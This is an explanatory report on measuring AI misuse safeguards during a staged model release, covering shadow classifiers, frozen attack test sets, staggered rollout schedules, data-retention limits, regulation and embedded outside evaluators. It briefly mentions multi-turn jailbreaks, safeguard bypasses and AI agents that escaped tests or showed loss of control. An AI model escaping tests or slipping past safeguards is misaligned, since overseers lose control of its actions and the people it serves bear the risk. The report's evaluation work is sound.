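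A new classifier may block fewer requests than the old one because it judges them differently or because the requests have changed. A developer can separate these effects by keeping the old classifier in shadow mode, where it flags requests without blocking them. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 requests per 10,000 sessions in October, and the new one blocks 45 in November. If the old classifier would have flagged 70 in November, different requests account for 30 of the fall and the new classifier for 25. Anthropic could use this method to estimate how much of the 55% fall in blocks on Fable 5.2 came from security professionals moving to Mythos. The split is approximate because people ask for different things when a classifier interrupts them less.

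The developer can separate changes in the system from changes in its users by rerunning a frozen set of test requests at every stage. If harm in live use rises while results on the frozen set stay the same, the likely causes are new users or new methods of attack. The set has to include conversations as well as single questions, because a model might answer the first message properly and give harmful information after the user has reframed the request several times. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations (reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

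But if a new model refuses the second message in a scripted conversation, the third may no longer make sense. The developer could freeze an automated attack program instead of its prompts, so that every version of the system faces an attacker with the same abilities. Any frozen test will go out of date as real attackers learn. When the developer adds new tests, it should run the previous version of the system on them too, or it won't know whether a worse score reflects a weaker system or a harder test.

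### Measuring harm the same way at every stage

To learn how much harm gets past the safeguards, reviewers have to read a random sample of sessions and score them by one written standard, even if the usage policy changes in the meantime. Because harmful completions are rare, reviewers should read a larger share of the risky sessions and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a fixed scoring program ranks 1 million sessions by risk. Reviewers read all of the riskiest 1,000 and find 30 harmful completions. They read one in ten of the next 20,000 and find 2, which represent about 20. The estimate for these 21,000 sessions is therefore about 50 harmful completions.

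If reviewers read 3,000 of the other 979,000 sessions and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 980 harmful completions among them. The sample can therefore track changes among sessions that look risky, but it puts only a loose limit on the total. Reviewers shouldn't know which stage a session came from, and they should occasionally rescore old sessions to check that they still apply the standard the same way.

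Counts of sessions and attempts for each user group provide the denominators. Of the five factors behind a recorded incident, they help evaluators tell whether heavier use, more misuse per session or weaker safeguards led to a higher incident count. The count of attempts has to include blocked ones, because otherwise evaluators can't tell whether a safeguard discouraged people from trying or only stopped them when they did.

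The developer's records don't include misuse that it missed or that moved to a competitor. To find those cases, an evaluator needs outside sources, such as reports from victims, security companies and software maintainers. These reports can also help estimate how much misuse the developer detects. Suppose the developer finds 40 incidents, outsiders report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The developer found half of the outsiders' cases. If it also found half of all cases, there were about 80. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

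The calculation assumes that the two sources find cases independently. If both mostly notice blatant attacks, their lists will overlap more and the real total will exceed 80. Victims also rarely know which model an attacker used, so the developer would have to match their reports to its own records before deleting those records.

### A schedule for four stages

Records can't separate the effects of changes that always happen together, so the developer also has to plan when to make each change. Suppose it opens a model to partners, businesses and subscribers on the same day, with low usage limits. Over the next three stages, it wants to add a classifier (C), a stricter usage policy (P), a repair prompted by testing (R) and higher usage limits (H). In this invented example, C removes 8 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions, P removes 3, R removes 5 and H adds 4.

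In the simplest plan, all four changes start in stage 2. Here are their columns, with a 0 for each stage without the change and a 1 for each stage with it:

| One date | Partners | Businesses | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier (C)** | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| **Policy (P)** | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| **Repair (R)** | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| **Higher limits (H)** | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

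If interest in misuse also fades, and every group's rate would have fallen by 2 anyway, all three rates fall by 14 in stage 2. The evaluator can't divide the 14 among the four changes. They can't even tell that the package removed 12, because every group received it.

Delaying some of these changes until stage 3 in some groups would help, but not enough. Three groups provide only two independent comparisons in any one stage, and there are four effects to estimate. The groups therefore have to differ in at least two stages. In the next plan, C and P start in stage 2 and R and H in stage 3, but each change reaches only one group at first. The other two groups get it one stage later:

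| Staggered dates | Partners | Businesses | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier (C)** | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| **Policy (P)** | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| **Repair (R)** | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 |
| **Higher limits (H)** | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

No two columns are now the same. Suppose outside events alone would have put every group's rate 2 below its stage 1 level in stage 2, 4 above it in stage 3 and 1 above it in stage 4. The evaluator would observe these rates:

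| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | 30 | 20 (C) | 18 (C, P, R) | 19 (all) |
| **Businesses** | 40 | 35 (P) | 37 (C, P, H) | 29 (all) |
| **Subscribers** | 50 | 48 (none) | 43 (C, P) | 39 (all) |

Subscribers are the comparison group for all four estimates, each of which starts from stage 1:

C = (20 − 30) − (48 − 50) = −8

P = (35 − 40) − (48 − 50) = −3

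R = (18 − 30) − (43 − 50) = −5

H = (37 − 40) − (43 − 50) = +4

The evaluator can check the assumptions at stage 4, when every group has all four changes. The three rates should then have moved by the same amount since stage 1, and here each has fallen by 11. If they had moved by different amounts, the evaluator would know that an assumption was wrong, but not which one.

The estimates assume parallel trends and that each change works equally well in every group. If the classifier removed 12 among subscribers instead of 8, their stage 3 rate would be 39, and the estimate for the repair would shrink from −5 to −1. The stage 4 check would reveal this, because subscribers' rate would have fallen by 15 since stage 1 and the others' by 11. The developer could avoid most of the problem by randomly dividing each type of customer among the three timetables, so that the groups differ only in their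 dates and by chance.

Even with random assignment, blocked users may open accounts in another group, and a classifier that partners have had for two stages may work better or worse than one that subscribers have just received. The −8 is the effect of the classifier alone, but a developer deciding whether to keep it in stage 4 needs its effect alongside the other three changes, which may differ. A small holdback group without the classifier in stage 4 would measure that effect. Each estimate also combines four rates instead of two, so each group needs roughly twice as many sessions per stage as in a simple randomised comparison for the same precision.

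The schedule doesn't estimate the staging effect at all, because no group gets the model without stages.

### What to fix in advance

Even with good data, an evaluator can choose whichever analysis gives the answer they prefer. If a developer tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analysis plan written before the stage starts prevents this by fixing the main outcome and how reviewers will score it. Such a plan would have made clear whether Anthropic's 60% improvement in September meant false positives or all interventions. It could also have specified whether a bypass counts as a failure when other models offer the same help.

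The plan should also specify the groups to compare, the baseline, and whether the evaluator will measure changes as differences or percentages. In the schedule above, subscribers are the comparison group and stage 1 is the baseline. An evaluator who could switch to another comparison group after seeing the results could probably find one that made the classifier look better.

A stopping rule is necessary because people like to look at results early. An evaluator who checks five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, instead of 5%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. The developer can set a separate limit on harm and give everyone the classifier once the groups without it reach that limit. But a test that ends this way tends to exaggerate the classifier's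 benefit, because a run of bad luck in those groups makes it more likely to stop early.

### Urgency, privacy and secrecy

Staggering the dates makes some users wait for a safeguard. If businesses and subscribers have 2 million sessions in stage 2, delaying the classifier for them allows about 160 additional harmful completions. That may be too many, and for some safeguards any delay would be unacceptable. For example, Anthropic could hardly have withheld the July classifier from half of Fable 5's users, because it had built the classifier to address a bypass that led to a government order.

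In such cases, the developer can give everyone the urgent safeguard and delay something else, such as a change to usage limits or prices, which can usually wait a week. An urgent classifier can also fit into an existing schedule. If every group gets it at the start of stage 3 and it works equally well in all of them, it lowers their rates together and leaves the estimates for R and H unchanged. The new classifier's own effect remains unknown, but keeping the previous one in shadow mode would show which additional requests the new one blocks.

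Privacy protections limit the evidence available to evaluators. Anthropic deletes prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models after 30 days unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them, according to its *Covered Models*. An evaluator reviewing July's sessions in December would therefore have a very unrepresentative sample, made up mainly of sessions Anthropic had investigated. Reviewers need to draw and score their sample within the 30 days, and can then keep the scores without the conversations.

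Some business customers temporarily have zero data retention, so reviewers would have no conversations from them to sample. Real-time classifiers still cover their traffic, so Anthropic could count their sessions and blocked requests. Anthropic already retained data from consumer plans, so reviewers could sample those conversations.

Losing one group from the sample can look like a change in safety. Suppose businesses account for 40% of sessions and have 2 harmful completions per 100,000, while consumers account for 60% and have 12. The overall rate is 8. If all the businesses switch to zero retention, the rate in the remaining sample rises to 12, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The evaluator should report each group separately and say which groups the sample doesn't cover.

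Anthropic's long-term solution is the replacement system, which leaves the records with the customer. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough to catch sophisticated misuse. Under the new system, customers can hold the encryption keys. Automated monitoring looks for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends warnings to the customer.

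Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version of the option was due on 23 November 2026. Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the cloud provider runs Anthropic software that occasionally scans them. The software alerts Anthropic to possible problems, but Anthropic can't see the related data. If an update doubled the number of alerts, Anthropic couldn't tell on its own whether the software was catching more misuse or making more mistakes.

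Customers could fill that gap without sharing any conversations. They could review a random sample against Anthropic's written standard and return only totals, such as the number of sessions read, harmful completions found and alerts confirmed. However, a bank's staff may be reluctant to report misuse by their colleagues. Outsiders may soon have even less to sample at OpenAI. Metz reported that the company was testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from it even while its models process them.

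Confidentiality is the other obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A live change log could tell attackers which accounts lack a classifier, and session counts could reveal how well a product is selling. Publishing the log after a stage ends would remove most of the security risk. To protect sales information, an outside evaluator could inspect the counts and publish only the rates and margins of error.

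### Access under the law

European law gives regulators a right to some of this information. Under *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks should track serious incidents and report relevant information and possible corrective measures. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code also calls for a full risk management process before a new release or a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

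Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the European Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing.

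She also said that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing and to monitor models after release, and that the Commission had asked about both. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only requests for information. The Commission's questions concern agents that escaped from tests, so the answers may reveal little about misuse by the public during a staged release.

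A change log for regulators may also record the wrong things. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, included record keeping and a changelog in a template based partly on the EU code. But that changelog covers updates to a company's safety framework, the document setting out how it manages risk, so it wouldn't necessarily show that a classifier reached subscribers on one day and cloud customers on another.

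California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days. These reports describe each incident but don't give the number of sessions or attempts behind it. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI has the same gap. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out, nobody can calculate an incident rate or compare it with another developer's.

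Government laboratories see more before a release than after it. In June, Anthropic promised to give its US government partners the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that the partners could test them independently. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its November release. A government laboratory would be a good place to keep a frozen test set, because the developer couldn't train on requests it had never seen. But pre-release tests provide no data on live users.

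### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and be able to examine serious incidents and companies' deployment and safeguard practices. That scope is broad enough to include the records needed to evaluate a staged release.

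Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

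Accounts differ on METR's access to customer data, which matters for sampling sessions. NDTV listed customer data among the things METR can't see, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* listed it among the things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. If METR can see the data, it could check whether Anthropic's reviewers score sessions consistently. Otherwise, it would have to rely on their scores.

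METR's published work for Anthropic that autumn examined the parts of the August risk report on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and on automated research, in reviews that METR lists under 20 October and 5 November. The reviews did not cover misuse by the public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI limited the initial assessments to models during training and internal use, so they don't cover the effects of a public release.

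The arrangements are also short. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A follow-up planned for early 2027 would be more relevant to staged release, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform its release decisions.

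Critics argue that OpenAI has fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the projects but objected that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a staged release, that check would include whether each safeguard reached its intended users on the date OpenAI claimed.

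None of these laws or agreements appears to require a change log by user group, or session counts alongside incident reports. METR is probably in the best position to ask for them. A change log, tier dates, version tags and usage counts don't contain customers' conversations, so Anthropic could share them even if it can't share customer data. But METR can inspect them only if Anthropic kept them during the release.
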